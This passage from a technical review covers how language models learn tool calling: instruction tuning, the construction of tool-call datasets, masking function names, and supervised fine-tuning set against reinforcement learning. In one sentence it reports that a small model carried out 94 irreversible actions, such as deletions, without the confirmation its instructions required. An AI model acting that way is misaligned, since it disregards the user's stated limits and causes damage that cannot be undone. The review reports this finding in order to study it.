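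This is good evidence that a model can make fluent tool calls without completing tasks, but weaker evidence about what caused each change. Stage 2 added instructions, but it also changed the learning rate and the overall quality of the data. Stage 3 added trajectories and a longer context together, and long repairs need a long context. For testing, the team used a standard method to extend the stage 2 model beyond its 8,000 tokens, which may not work as well as training at that length. The instruction data was also part of pretraining, so the study doesn't directly measure a separate instruction-tuning stage. It covers one model, and this part covers only software repair.

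The figures also depend on the format the model has to write in. In a separate test on 100 of the tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resolved 33.00% with the team's format and 4.33% when it had to write everything in JSON. MiMo-V2.5, another open base model, resolved 42.00% with the team's format and 14.67% with JSON. Many tool interfaces require JSON, so a base model may look much less capable in ordinary use than it does here. Qwen's rate also fell to 24.00% without the borrowed opening steps.

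Models seem to learn to recover from errors later in training. After a failed test, Qwen's base version made a valid new edit 31.80% of the time, compared with 63.78% for the post-trained version. MiMo's rate rose from 28.28% to 57.27%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning either, and the post-trained models also ran in the standard agent software.

Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples to teach them to follow instructions. The two weakest went from resolving about 7% of tasks to about 19%, whereas Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each gained only about 3 percentage points. Difficulty following instructions may therefore have held the weaker models back more, although the change in agent software also affects this comparison.

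### AgentBench and the open models of 2023

Three years earlier, open models struggled with both the interface and the task. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including an operating system, a database, a card game and a shopping website. It scaled the scores so that the average model would get 1 in each environment. Commercial models averaged 2.15 overall and open models 0.51. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the best open model, CodeLlama 34B, scored 0.96.

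The failures varied by environment. In the database tasks, 53.3% of attempts ended because the model broke the required format, and in the household tasks, 64.1% ended because it chose an action that wasn't available. Liu and colleagues attribute both mainly to poor instruction following. In the knowledge-graph tasks, 67.9% of attempts ran out of turns or fell into repetition, which they see as a weakness over many turns. Better instruction tuning would probably help more with the first two problems than with the third.

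Liu and colleagues also compared two open models with the same base, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat. Vicuna's developers tuned it on conversations with OpenAI's models that users had shared. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 2 scored 0.77, a difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to the quality of the data. Vicuna did better in web shopping, with 41.7 against 25.3, but far worse in the card game, with 0.1 against 26.4.

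Training on code had mixed effects too. CodeLlama 13B scored 43.8 in web shopping, against 25.3 for Llama 2 13B, but it scored 0.0 in the card game and had a lower overall score than Llama 2 13B. The team suggests that code training helps with fixed procedures and may harm more general thinking. This explanation is fairly speculative because it is based on two model families and one card game.

Open models have improved a great deal since then. In tests by Qin and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5 resolved 74.00% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after post-training. The *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) lists overall BFCL V4 scores of 56.07 for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 54.37 for the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, both open models. These figures can't be compared directly with AgentBench scores, and some of the SWE-bench repairs may have been in the models' pretraining data, since the projects are public. The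 recent models are also often much larger than those in AgentBench, which left out open models above 70 billion parameters, so better instruction data is at most one of several reasons for the progress.

### Is a good tool description enough?

If instruction tuning teaches a model to read a schema as an instruction, a clear enough schema might make tool training unnecessary. Some evidence supports this. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) added task instructions to the system prompt for Qwen3-4B, which raised the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations from 22.9% to 37.5%. Repeating the original prompt to match the new length gave only 23.6%, so the gain came from the content of the instructions. Each figure comes from one run, but the gain is much larger than the variation of up to 3 points between runs. *Verification-Guided Context Optimization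 for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-Editors* (2025) found that editing tool documentation also improved how well models chose tools and filled in parameters on BFCL.

Tool names matter as well as explanations. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) observed that small models often call a plausible tool that isn't in the schema. The travel assistant might call "update_booking" when the tool is actually named "modify_reservation". The team asked each model to suggest 32 names for a tool from its description, then renamed the tool to the suggestion with the most close variants, assuming it was the most familiar. Calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80% without any training.

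This method improved the model's choice of tools more than its handling of arguments. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing the tool rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, but its accuracy at identifying the parameters rose only from 17.1% to 18.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.6% on parameters with the original names. The test has only 105 cases, but the gap between the two models on parameters is far too large to be noise.

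*Live API-Bench* (2025) ran the opposite experiment, replacing function names with "func" and a number but keeping the descriptions. Accuracy fell slightly on one dataset and severely on two others. This is evidence against the idea that a description is enough, because a model that fully understood the descriptions should have needed the names much less.

Very small models may not produce a readable call. Kovalenko and Redchych tested Phi-4-mini, an instruction-tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters, using the official BFCL scorer, and it scored zero in every category that needs a call. In 86% of its answers it wrote prose, often with the call as Python code. When they re-scored the answers leniently, it reached 24.7% on the non-live requests. Fine-tuning on tool data raised it to 74.5% under the official scorer, so format explains only about a third of the gain.

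*GenTool* (2025) also measures format and tool choice separately. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the right format in 40.12% of cases and chose the right tool in 29.02%. Fine-tuning on a basic set of tool examples raised the format score to 99.88% but the tool score only to 31.63%. More carefully constructed examples raised the tool score to 86.31%.

Even a model that writes good tool calls may break a plainly stated rule. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 88.0% on BFCL's non-live requests. Kovalenko and Redchych gave it 498 simulated office tasks and instructed it in the prompt to confirm before any irreversible action. It made 94 irreversible changes, such as deletions, without confirmation, and completed only about half of the tasks.

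One possible reason is that the model can read a tool's description but can't work out what a call will do. In *MetaTool* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed six tasks to train this ability. They ran tools without any user's goal, recorded the state before and after each call, and hid one part of the record for the model to predict.

| Task | What the model predicts | In the booking example |
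|---|---|---|
| Effect | The state after a call | The booking's date after the change |
| Decision-making | The call that leads from one state to another | The call that moves the 12th to the 19th |
| Reversion | The state before a call | The original date |
| Input boundary | Whether a call can succeed | Whether a cancelled booking can be moved |
| Output boundary | Whether any call can reach a given state | Whether one call can move two bookings |
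| Counterfactual | The result of a different call | The date if the call had named the 20th |

The team tested this on three planning puzzles: building a word with two letter operations, stacking blocks, and moving packages by truck and plane. LLaMA3-8B-instruct solved about 6% of each. Training on recorded solutions raised this to 9.5%, 19.2% and 8.2%, respectively, and training on the solutions and the six tasks together raised it to 32.1%, 37.5% and 30.1%. The combined set had more examples, which may account for some of the difference. But training on the six tasks alone beat training on recorded solutions on the first two puzzles, with 15.5% and 31.0%.

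For these tools at least, putting examples of the six tasks in the prompt didn't help the way training did. GPT-4's scores fell slightly on the word and block puzzles, and from 46.6% to 37.0% on the package puzzle.

On ToolBench, which uses thousands of real web APIs, LLaMA3-8B-instruct completed almost none of the requests despite having the documentation. That may partly reflect unreadable calls, as with Phi-4-mini. The model completed 37.2% after training on recorded solutions, and 45.9% with the six tasks added. ChatGPT completed 37.8% and GPT-4 57.2% from the documentation, so the stronger model made better use of it. However, if OpenAI's unpublished training data included tool calls, these scores are not evidence that instruction tuning alone was enough.

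## What do datasets of tool calls teach, and how are they built?

Tool datasets train a model on recorded solutions, which people rarely write by hand. For most public datasets, one language model writes the requests, the same model or another solves them, and the builders decide which results to keep. A model trained on the data gets no practice with anything the builders filtered out.

### From self-labelled text to live servers

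Toolformer, which researchers at Meta released in 2023, labelled its own training text. The model read ordinary web text and proposed places where a tool call might help. In "four nights at 80 euros cost 320 euros", it might insert a calculator call for 4 × 80 just before the answer. Software ran each call, and the researchers kept it only if the call and its result made the following words clearly easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with these calls included. The method needs only a few handwritten examples per tool, but it suits only tools that supply information. A call that moves a booking would not make the following words easier to predict, so the filter would reject it. The researchers also generated the calls for each tool separately, so the data had no examples of one tool using another's result.

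Gorilla, from the same year, built its training data from documentation. GPT-4 wrote example requests for interfaces to machine-learning models, and the model being trained learned to write the matching call. In one version, each prompt also included documentation from a search system, so the model could learn to follow the current documentation when an interface changed. Each example ended with the model's answer, so the model never had to react to the result of a call.

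ToolLLM, also from 2023, recorded whole solutions. It collected 16,464 web interfaces for the ToolBench dataset, then had ChatGPT write requests and solve them with real calls. When a series of calls reached a dead end, ChatGPT went back to an earlier step and tried a different call. ToolLLM kept the paths that reached an answer. This search solves more of the difficult requests than a single attempt does, so the dataset could include harder tasks.

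Many of the interfaces were unsuitable for reuse. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) cleaned the collection before using it in *APIGen* and kept only 3,539. They dropped some interfaces only because those took no arguments, but others timed out, returned errors or had badly parsed documentation.

APIGen's main contribution was to check every example in three steps. A model receives a few function descriptions and examples, then writes a new request and the calls that answer it. A program first checks that the output is readable and that the functions and arguments exist. It then runs the calls. Finally, another language model checks whether the results match the request. In the booking example, a call with an invented argument would fail the first check, and a call with a nonexistent booking number would probably fail the second. A call that successfully moves the customer to the 20th should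 fail the third.

The share of examples rejected depended heavily on which of four models wrote them. Each model produced about 40,000 examples, and only 34% of those from DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed all three checks, compared with 84% from the much larger DeepSeek-V2-Chat. When Liu and colleagues added rejected examples back into the training data, the trained models' BFCL scores fell, with a larger drop for the smaller model. They released about 60,000 verified examples, often called the xLAM dataset after the models they trained on it. Each example covers a single request and ends with the tool calls.

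ToolACE, from 2024, simulated the conversation as well. Language models played the user, the assistant and the tool, and the tools themselves were synthetic. Rules and another model then checked the dialogues. Because the builders didn't need working software, they could include as many kinds of tool as they liked. But a simulated tool can return whatever seems plausible, so a simulated booking system might accept a date that a real one would refuse.

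More recent collections use live software again, now through MCP servers. For *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) began with about 2,800 servers. They kept 871 that anyone could reach remotely without a password or key, then removed those with faulty tools, which left 495. Five models wrote tasks for these servers, the tasks were rated for quality and realism, and three models solved them with real calls. The result was 1.5 million trajectories, about 567,000 of them with several user turns. Xu and colleagues count 11,300 trajectories in ToolACE, 509 of them with several user turns.

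Excluding servers that need an account makes the data easier to collect and reproduce, but it probably removes most tools that change a user's own records. Xu and colleagues name Notion and GitHub as missing examples. A travel company's booking system would be missing for the same reason.

The wording of the requests matters too. If a request names the tool, as in "use the booking change tool", the model can choose correctly just by matching words. *MCP-Flow* (2025), another collection based on real servers, therefore instructs the model that writes requests not to name the tool or server or imitate the tool's description.

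### Olmo 3's tool data

The developers of Olmo 3 used both live and simulated tools, and their published figures show what each contributed.

| Dataset | Tools | Trajectories | Different functions | With several user turns | With several rounds of calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Real | 22,600 | 8 | None | 42.3% |
| Web search questions | Real | 6,600 | 3 | None | 76.1% |
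| SimFC | Simulated | 200,000 | 42,600 | 42.3% | 23.8% |

For the science questions, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini searched a database of academic papers. For the web questions, a GPT-5 agent used Google search and a tool that fetches pages. In both datasets, the user sends one message and the agent works until it can answer.

For SimFC, Ettinger and colleagues took function descriptions from the xLAM and ToolACE data and from public MCP servers, then used OpenAI models to write entire trajectories, including the user's messages and the tools' outputs. Some trajectories end in a refusal because a tool or necessary information is missing.

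The science dataset has about 2,800 trajectories for each of its eight search functions. From these, a model can learn how the functions behave, including what their results look like and when a second search is worthwhile. SimFC covers a much wider variety of functions but has fewer than five trajectories for each. A model can learn from it to read a function description it has never seen before, but sees too little of any one function to learn its quirks.

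Ettinger and colleagues found it easier to simulate several user turns than several rounds of calls for one request. This is probably because a user's next message can introduce almost anything, while a second call often has to use the result of the first. For example, the simulating model must invent a booking number, keep it consistent and give the assistant a reason to need it. Real software does this automatically, but every new function then needs working software that someone has to run.

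The trade-off is more about proportions than totals. About 47,600 SimFC trajectories have several rounds of calls, three times as many as in the two real datasets combined. Their quality is harder to judge because no software confirmed that the calls would work.

After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 38.0% on a set of questions about scientific papers, close to Qwen 3 8B (39.6%) and above Qwen 2.5 7B (29.8%). On BFCL it scored 48.9%, below both Qwen 3 (60.2%) and Qwen 2.5 (55.8%). The science test used the same eight functions as the training data, so Olmo may have learned those functions particularly well. The evidence is fairly weak because the test has 75 questions and the models differ in many other ways.

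### Which property teaches which skill?

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on progressively larger versions of Toucan. They tested each resulting model on BFCL V3 and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

| Training data | BFCL V3 | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 17.25% | 44.46% |
| Single-turn tasks | 60.16% | 15.50% | 36.95% |
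| + no-call examples | 64.74% | 16.75% | 41.63% |
| + varied versions of the tasks | 64.56% | 17.25% | 43.70% |
| + several user turns | 65.09% | 22.00% | 48.48% |

Training on single-turn tasks alone made the model better at BFCL but considerably worse at serving retail customers. This is probably because every example ended after one request, so the model learned to finish the job without going back to the customer. Adding examples with several user turns improved both customer-service scores while barely changing BFCL. Each step also added data, so volume may explain some of the later gains, but it is hard to see how volume would explain the difference between the tests.

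The no-call examples produced the largest single gain on BFCL, 4.58 points. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model needs them. Small models fine-tuned on the xLAM data became better at choosing a function but worse at recognising when none fitted. If every training example contains a call, the model never sees a case where the right answer is to call nothing.

To correct this, they took 7,500 existing examples, removed the right function from the list and replaced the answer with an empty one. They also varied the share of such examples in a training set of 10,000. A larger share made the model better at recognizing when no function fit, but worse at calling functions when one did. A share of about 10% gave the best overall balance, though they warn that this may differ for other models and data. About a third of the examples used to train the Toucan models had no tool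 call.

Training examples with a function removed teach a model to recognize when it lacks the right tool. They don't teach it to ask which of two bookings the customer means, because in that case the tool is available and only a value is missing. Learning to ask requires different examples, such as the SimFC refusals for missing information.

Parallel calls are several calls in one response, such as looking up the weather in two cities. Models seem to need separate training on them. In the June 2024 BFCL results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 92.5% at picking one function from several, but 30% at calling one function more than once. Their 7-billion-parameter xLAM model scored 90% on parallel calls, up from 37% for its base model. Its training data included many parallel examples, but it also improved from 39% to 81% on simple calls, so the parallel examples explain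 only part of the gain.

Verified datasets are weakest at teaching a model to handle error messages. APIGen discards any example whose call fails, and Toucan discards trajectories in which a tool reports a failure. These filters keep bad calls out of the training data, but they also remove cases in which an assistant reads that the 19th is full and looks for another date, at least when the software reports this as an error. Ettinger and colleagues expect trajectories from real software to teach a model to handle unexpected errors, but they give this as a reason for collecting them, not as a measured result.

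Simulated tools may not fill the gap, because a simulator based on documentation has little information to work with. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents on personal applications, notes that documentation often omits a tool's hidden constraints and error handling. Its builders therefore sent real servers both valid calls and calls meant to fail, and based their simulator on the recorded responses. Builders of training data could do the same.

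Putting tool data in a consistent format mostly teaches a model the form of a call. The Olmo 3 team converted all its tool data to one way of describing functions and one way of writing calls, and found this crucial for stable tool use. In preliminary experiments, marking the calls with dedicated tokens also worked better than marking them with ordinary text. Without such a conversion, a model trained on both xLAM and ToolACE data would have to learn two conventions, and the second would be useless if the software it is eventually used with accepts only one.

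### Hiding the function names

Correct examples can also teach a model to rely on a function's name instead of its description. If a function called "fetch_data" reads from a company's database throughout the training data, the model may later choose any function with that name, even one described as downloading a web page. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with arguments. A model that has learned to write "timeout" as a number of seconds may keep doing so when the new description requires text such as "10s".

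One experiment replaced the function and argument names in a benchmark, Seal-Tools, with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything needed to make the call, but the accuracy of xLAM's small model dropped sharply, which suggests that it had been choosing tools largely by name.

Their remedy, function masking, replaces names with meaningless strings during training. The change tool might appear as "k7Qz" with arguments "p3x" and "w9d", and the correct answer changes to match. The training code also randomises the default values and moves them into the descriptions. The model then has to read what each function does to find the right one. It can't memorise the new names either, because they can differ each time.

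Masking makes a model learn familiar tools more slowly, because it teaches the model to ignore names, which usually carry useful information. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples, heavy masking slowed its progress on Seal-Tools but improved its results on another benchmark, API-Bank.

Lin and colleagues applied their method to a DeepSeek-Coder model about the same size as the one behind xLAM. Averaged over five test sets, the new model scored 74.9 for correct functions and arguments, against 67.7 for xLAM. Almost all of the advantage came from two sets, including Nexus Raven, where it scored 83.4 against xLAM's 57.5. xLAM did better on both parts of API-Bank. The new model was also trained on the extra no-call examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from masking.

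Lee and colleagues took the opposite approach to the same problem and renamed tools to suit the model. Renaming requires no training but has to be repeated for each model and tool set. Whoever trains the model only has to apply masking once, and people who later connect their own tools can name them as they like.

### More examples or harder ones?

Dataset size seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four public datasets and averaged its scores on five tests.

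| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.85 |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 43.60 |
| Hammer | 210,000 | 43.74 |
| ToolACE | 12,000 | 44.71 |
| ToolRL | 4,000 | 46.06 |

Training on any one of the four datasets produces most of the available gain, and the smallest dataset gave the best average result. The ranking varies by test, though. Of the four models, the one trained on Hammer's data did best on Nexus Raven, and the one trained on xLAM did best on ToolAlpaca. The paper's own method used no existing dataset and scored 47.84. One copy of the model wrote tasks and another tried to solve them, and the writer received the highest reward when the solver succeeded about half the time. But that model was trained with reinforcement learning, so its small advantage may not come from the tasks.

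In *From Failure to Mastery*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also aim for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. They tested two small models on 2,095 tools and found 1,204 that both models used incorrectly. They built a graph from these, showing which tools depend on which others, then sampled sequences of calls that led to a difficult tool.

Hao and colleagues then also made the requests harder. A generator given the sequence "find the booking, then change its date" tends to write a request that lists those two steps. They instead had a model summarise the sequence as one imaginary tool, such as "postpone a trip", and wrote the request for that tool. The customer might say "I need to travel a week later", leaving the assistant to work out that it must find the booking first. A model then tried to solve each request with the real tools, with up to three attempts per step and hints after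 mistakes. The team kept a trajectory only if every call ended up correct.

The resulting 27,000 trajectories average 3.2 calls. SFT on them raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score on BFCL V3 from 22.13% to 49.65%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.75% after SFT on them, compared with 22.62% after training on about 119,000 Toucan examples. The two teams reported different scores for the untuned model (7.62% and 12.88%), so their setups don't match exactly, but the gap between the tuned models is much larger than that difference.

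It is less clear that difficulty is the main reason. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of the hard requests separately, using reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B improved from 22.13% to 54.38% without the hard requests and to 63.13% with them, so the hard requests account for about a fifth of the total improvement. The rest came from reinforcement learning and the other features of the data, which still included the tools that the small models had failed to use.

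### Learning one fixed set of tools

These datasets are all meant to prepare a model for tools it has not seen. A company whose assistant always uses the same tools might prefer a dataset that covers only those. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) went further and trained small models to plan without tool descriptions in the prompt.

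The setting was industrial equipment maintenance, with 23 tools on five servers. In one example, a user asks which failures of "Chiller 6" the available sensors could detect. The reference plan has four calls: find the chiller's identifier, list its sensors, list its known failure modes, and match the failures to the sensors. A teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the full tool descriptions while helping to create about 1,700 training examples. The student model received only the request and the required output format, so it had to learn the tools' names, arguments and usual order from the examples.

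The team trained the students with a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The team then tested the students on 30 scenarios that were not in the training data.

| Gemma 4 E4B | Prompt length | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with descriptions | About 2,400 tokens | 0.47 |
| Untuned, without descriptions | About 128 tokens | 0 |
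| Tuned, without descriptions | About 128 tokens | 0.635 |

The planning score compares the set of tools in the model's plan with the set in the reference plan. A plan for the chiller that included three of the four right tools and one wrong one would score 0.75. The score ignores the order of the calls and their argument values. A judge model that considered both also rated the tuned model higher, at 3.60 out of 5 against 2.88. Qwen3-4B had a planning score of 0.605 after the same training.

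This is good evidence that a small model can store a tool set of this size in its weights. It doesn't show that leaving out the descriptions helps, because Shemla and colleagues did not test the tuned model with the descriptions in the prompt. The 1,700 examples taught the tuned model both which tools exist and how to plan for this equipment, and an untuned model had neither advantage. Small differences are also unreliable, because there were only 30 scenarios and mostly single training runs. A second run with the same settings received 3.88 from the judge.

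Another comparison suggests that training on example plans helps more than training on facts about the tools. Training on about 1,200 example plans alone gave a judge score of 3.90. Training on about 500 examples that only described the tools, including each tool's server and arguments, gave 2.59, lower than the untuned model with descriptions. The sets differ in size, but the plans contain the same names and arguments in the context where the model will use them.

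Cutting the prompt length by 94.7% saves money, but it may lower the cost by a smaller percentage because many services store repeated text, such as a fixed list of tools, and charge less for it. The training also made both models noticeably worse at general questions.

### When the tools change

Developers can add a tool to a model that reads tool descriptions in its prompt by adding a description, but they must retrain a model that stores its tools in its weights. Shemla and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend storing tools in the weights when the tool set changes slowly, but they did not test what happens after the tool set changes.

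Some changes would cause failures that are easy to notice. If the travel company added a tool for choosing seats, the assistant would never use it, and customers who asked for a window seat would get no help. If the company renamed the argument "new_date" to "travel_date", the assistant would keep writing the old name, and the software would probably reject every call.

A change in what a tool does is more dangerous. If the refund tool used to refund one flight and now refunds the whole trip, the old call still works. The assistant would keep making it, and nothing in the prompt would indicate the change.

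One compromise is to rely on the model's stored knowledge for unchanged tools and describe only the changed ones in the prompt. This might work, but as in the "timeout" example, models can follow an old meaning even when the prompt gives the new one. Training with masked names, or with retrieved documentation as in Gorilla, should make a model more likely to follow the prompt, but it also gives up much of the benefit of leaving the descriptions out.

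Retraining after each change is more reliable, and the computing cost is low. Gemma's training took 56 minutes on one A100 processor, which costs less than $4 at the team's rental price. The company would also need example plans that use the new tools and omit the old ones, and it would have to test the unchanged tools in case retraining had made the model worse at using them.

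## Does imitation or trial and error carry over better to unfamiliar tools?

Trial and error seems to carry over slightly better, but not reliably. Supervised fine-tuning often makes a model slightly worse on datasets it did not train on. Reinforcement learning does this less often, though in a few cases it has caused very large drops in performance. The choice of training examples matters about as much as the method.

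### A controlled comparison across six model sizes

The best evidence comes from a controlled comparison that Laskar and colleagues published in September 2026. They trained each of six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) separately on xLAM, ToolACE, Glaive (a public collection of conversations with occasional function calls) and a mixture of the three. In each case they tried SFT, GRPO, and a combination that used half of the examples for SFT and the other half for GRPO. Their SFT used LoRA.

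All the models had the same prompt and tool format. The team removed near-duplicates, which cut Glaive by more than half, and then held back 1,000 examples from each dataset for testing. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every reference call. The datasets make quite different demands:

| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
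| With several turns | 0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
| With several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% |
| With no call | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |

When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings and always beat the untrained model. In the other three settings, all on Glaive, it was behind by 1.2 points or less. On xLAM, the average score across the six model sizes was 73.7% before training, 83.2% after GRPO and 87.8% after SFT. SFT's lead is probably not an artefact of the scoring, because GRPO's reward came from the same scoring code as the test, which should have favoured GRPO.

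The results were closer when the training and test datasets differed. GRPO came first in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6, and GRPO's average lead over SFT was under one point. However, 18 of these settings involve the mixture, which contains training examples from every test dataset, so they don't really measure transfer. GRPO came first in 25 of the other 36 and led SFT in those 36 by an average of 1.4 points.

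That small average comes from much larger differences that mostly cancel out. These are the average scores over the six model sizes:

| Training data → test data | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM → ToolACE | 26.0% | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| xLAM → Glaive | 44.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| ToolACE → xLAM | 73.7% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| ToolACE → Glaive | 44.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
| Glaive → xLAM | 73.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% |
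| Glaive → ToolACE | 26.0% | 23.2% | 28.0% |

GRPO is ahead in five of the six rows and far behind in the other. SFT left the model below its untrained score in 24 of the 36 settings, compared with six for GRPO. Many of these drops are only a point or two, about the sampling error for 1,000 test examples, but the direction is fairly consistent.

The largest losses were on xLAM. SFT on Glaive lowered the 0.6B model's score from 66.0% to 45.5%, and the 1.7B model's from 68.1% to 43.5%. Laskar and colleagues suspect the cause is Glaive's narrow format, in which a response rarely needs more than one call. About 54% of xLAM's examples need several calls at once, so a model that never made more than one could score at most about 46%, which is consistent with both results. If a customer asked the travel assistant to move two bookings, such a model would move only one.

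GRPO on Glaive had the opposite effect and raised the xLAM score at every size. This may be because a model learns little under GRPO from simple requests it already gets right, so its handling of more complicated ones may not change. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the form of the examples even when it already gets them right.

GRPO's losses came from training on ToolACE, and they are harder to explain. When tested on xLAM, the 4B model fell from 76.6% to 41.4%, the 0.6B model from 66.0% to 46.8% and the 32B model from 78.3% to 57.0%. The other three sizes improved by between 1.5 and 5.4 points. Because only some sizes got worse, the cause looks more like unstable training than a general property of the method. The 4B model even got worse on ToolACE itself, from 28.1% to 25.5%. Repeated runs would help settle this, but the study gives only one result per setting.

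The ToolACE and Glaive scores are also harder to interpret than the xLAM scores, because every xLAM example needs a call. About 73% of Glaive's training examples need no call, so a model that never called a tool should score around 73% on similar test examples. Yet no model scored above 48.3%, even after training on Glaive. The scoring probably handles no-call examples in a way that the published definition doesn't cover.

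### Mixed data, LoRA and the study's limits

Training on the mixture avoided almost all of this damage. Across both methods, all sizes and all three tests, only one of 36 scores fell below the untrained model's, by 0.2 points. With SFT, the mixture averaged 82.5% on xLAM, 30.2% on ToolACE and 45.9% on Glaive, compared with 87.8%, 30.5% and 46.7% for models trained only on the matching dataset. The mixture contained about 49,700 examples, fewer than xLAM alone, so the benefit came from variety rather than volume. A fourth dataset that wasn't in the mixture would have been a better test of unfamiliar tools.

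The team also used the 4B model to compare LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Each score below is for a model trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 28.1% | 45.3% |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.0% | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| SFT of all weights | 80.4% | 22.8% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 83.3% | 25.5% | 46.1% |

GRPO does better than full fine-tuning but worse than LoRA on all three datasets. With full fine-tuning as the only baseline, reinforcement learning would have looked better even on familiar data.

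Laskar and colleagues think LoRA did better than full fine-tuning because it preserves more of what the model could already do. This doesn't seem to fully explain the results on the training dataset itself, where old abilities should matter least. Full fine-tuning made the model worse on two of the three datasets, which suggests that the training settings may have been poor. The team reports only one learning rate for full fine-tuning and one model size, so the gap might be smaller with others.

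The study has other limits. It mostly tests single calls rather than recovery from mistakes, where a model should benefit most from learning from its own attempts. All six models come from one family and had already been through their developer's post-training.

The two methods also used very different amounts of computing, because GRPO generates eight attempts for every example. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that the model learned nothing from up to 80% of tasks, because all the attempts at each one earned the same reward. SFT would probably compare more favorably if both methods used the same amount of computing.

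Each stage of the combined runs used only half of the examples, so the runs' weak results don't show that SFT prepares a model poorly for reinforcement learning when a developer has enough data for both.

### Why earlier studies found a larger advantage

Two studies from 2025 favoured reinforcement learning more strongly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four models on 4,000 examples from ToolACE, xLAM and Hammer's data with masked names. They reported these overall scores on BFCL V3:

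| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

GRPO has a large lead on the Qwen models but none on Llama. The biggest gap, at 7B, is due in large part to a weak baseline. SFT on 4,000 examples lowered the 7B model's accuracy on BFCL's non-live calls from 66.0% to 45.2%, even though these are the simplest calls in the test and the training data contained many like them. The baseline results for SFT on 400 examples are identical for the 3B and 7B models in six of seven columns, probably because of a copying error.

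Some direct evidence also suggests that SFT could have done better. Acikgoz and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with ToolRL's, later fine-tuned the same 1.5B model on ToolRL's 4,000 examples. It reached 62.0% on API-Bank, compared with 47.1% for ToolRL's own SFT baseline and 63.2% for GRPO. The two papers must have scored API-Bank differently, since the untrained model gets 19.1% in one and 30.7% in the other. Still, the second SFT result is close enough to GRPO's to make a 16-point advantage for GRPO hard to believe.

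ToolRL's most relevant test for unfamiliar tools used Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts. The models had a web search tool, could phrase their searches freely and were graded only on their final answers. GRPO gave the best result for all four models. The 7B model's accuracy was 69.6% before training, 30.4% after SFT and 72.0% after GRPO. GRPO therefore preserved the model's existing ability but added little to it, while SFT greatly reduced it. The 1.5B model gained much more from GRPO, rising from 20.8% to 44.0%, compared with 23.2% after SFT.

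Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, also reported large gains over SFT. Their 7B model, trained with GRPO on xLAM data, beat the released xLAM-8B model by 6.4 points on BFCL's single-turn requests. But an 8B model can't share a base with a 7B one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The same paper contains a fairer experiment, which gave each method the same 5,518 ToolACE examples:

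| Training | BFCL single-turn average |
|---|---|
| SFT on the calls only | 81.47% |
| SFT on reasoning and calls | 82.71% |
| SFT on half, then GRPO on the other half | 83.17% |
| GRPO on half | 83.01% |
| GRPO on all | 83.24% |

Here GRPO leads SFT by 0.5 points if the SFT examples include reasoning, and by 1.8 if they don't. GRPO also has the practical advantage of needing only the correct calls, and it did nearly as well with half of them. Zhang and colleagues took the reasoning in the SFT examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

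The three studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Neither ToolRL nor Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1 trained on BFCL, so their tests are closer to Laskar and colleagues' transfer settings, where GRPO also did slightly better. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the SFT baselines. Laskar and colleagues point out that neither earlier study systematically compared reinforcement learning with a matched LoRA baseline.

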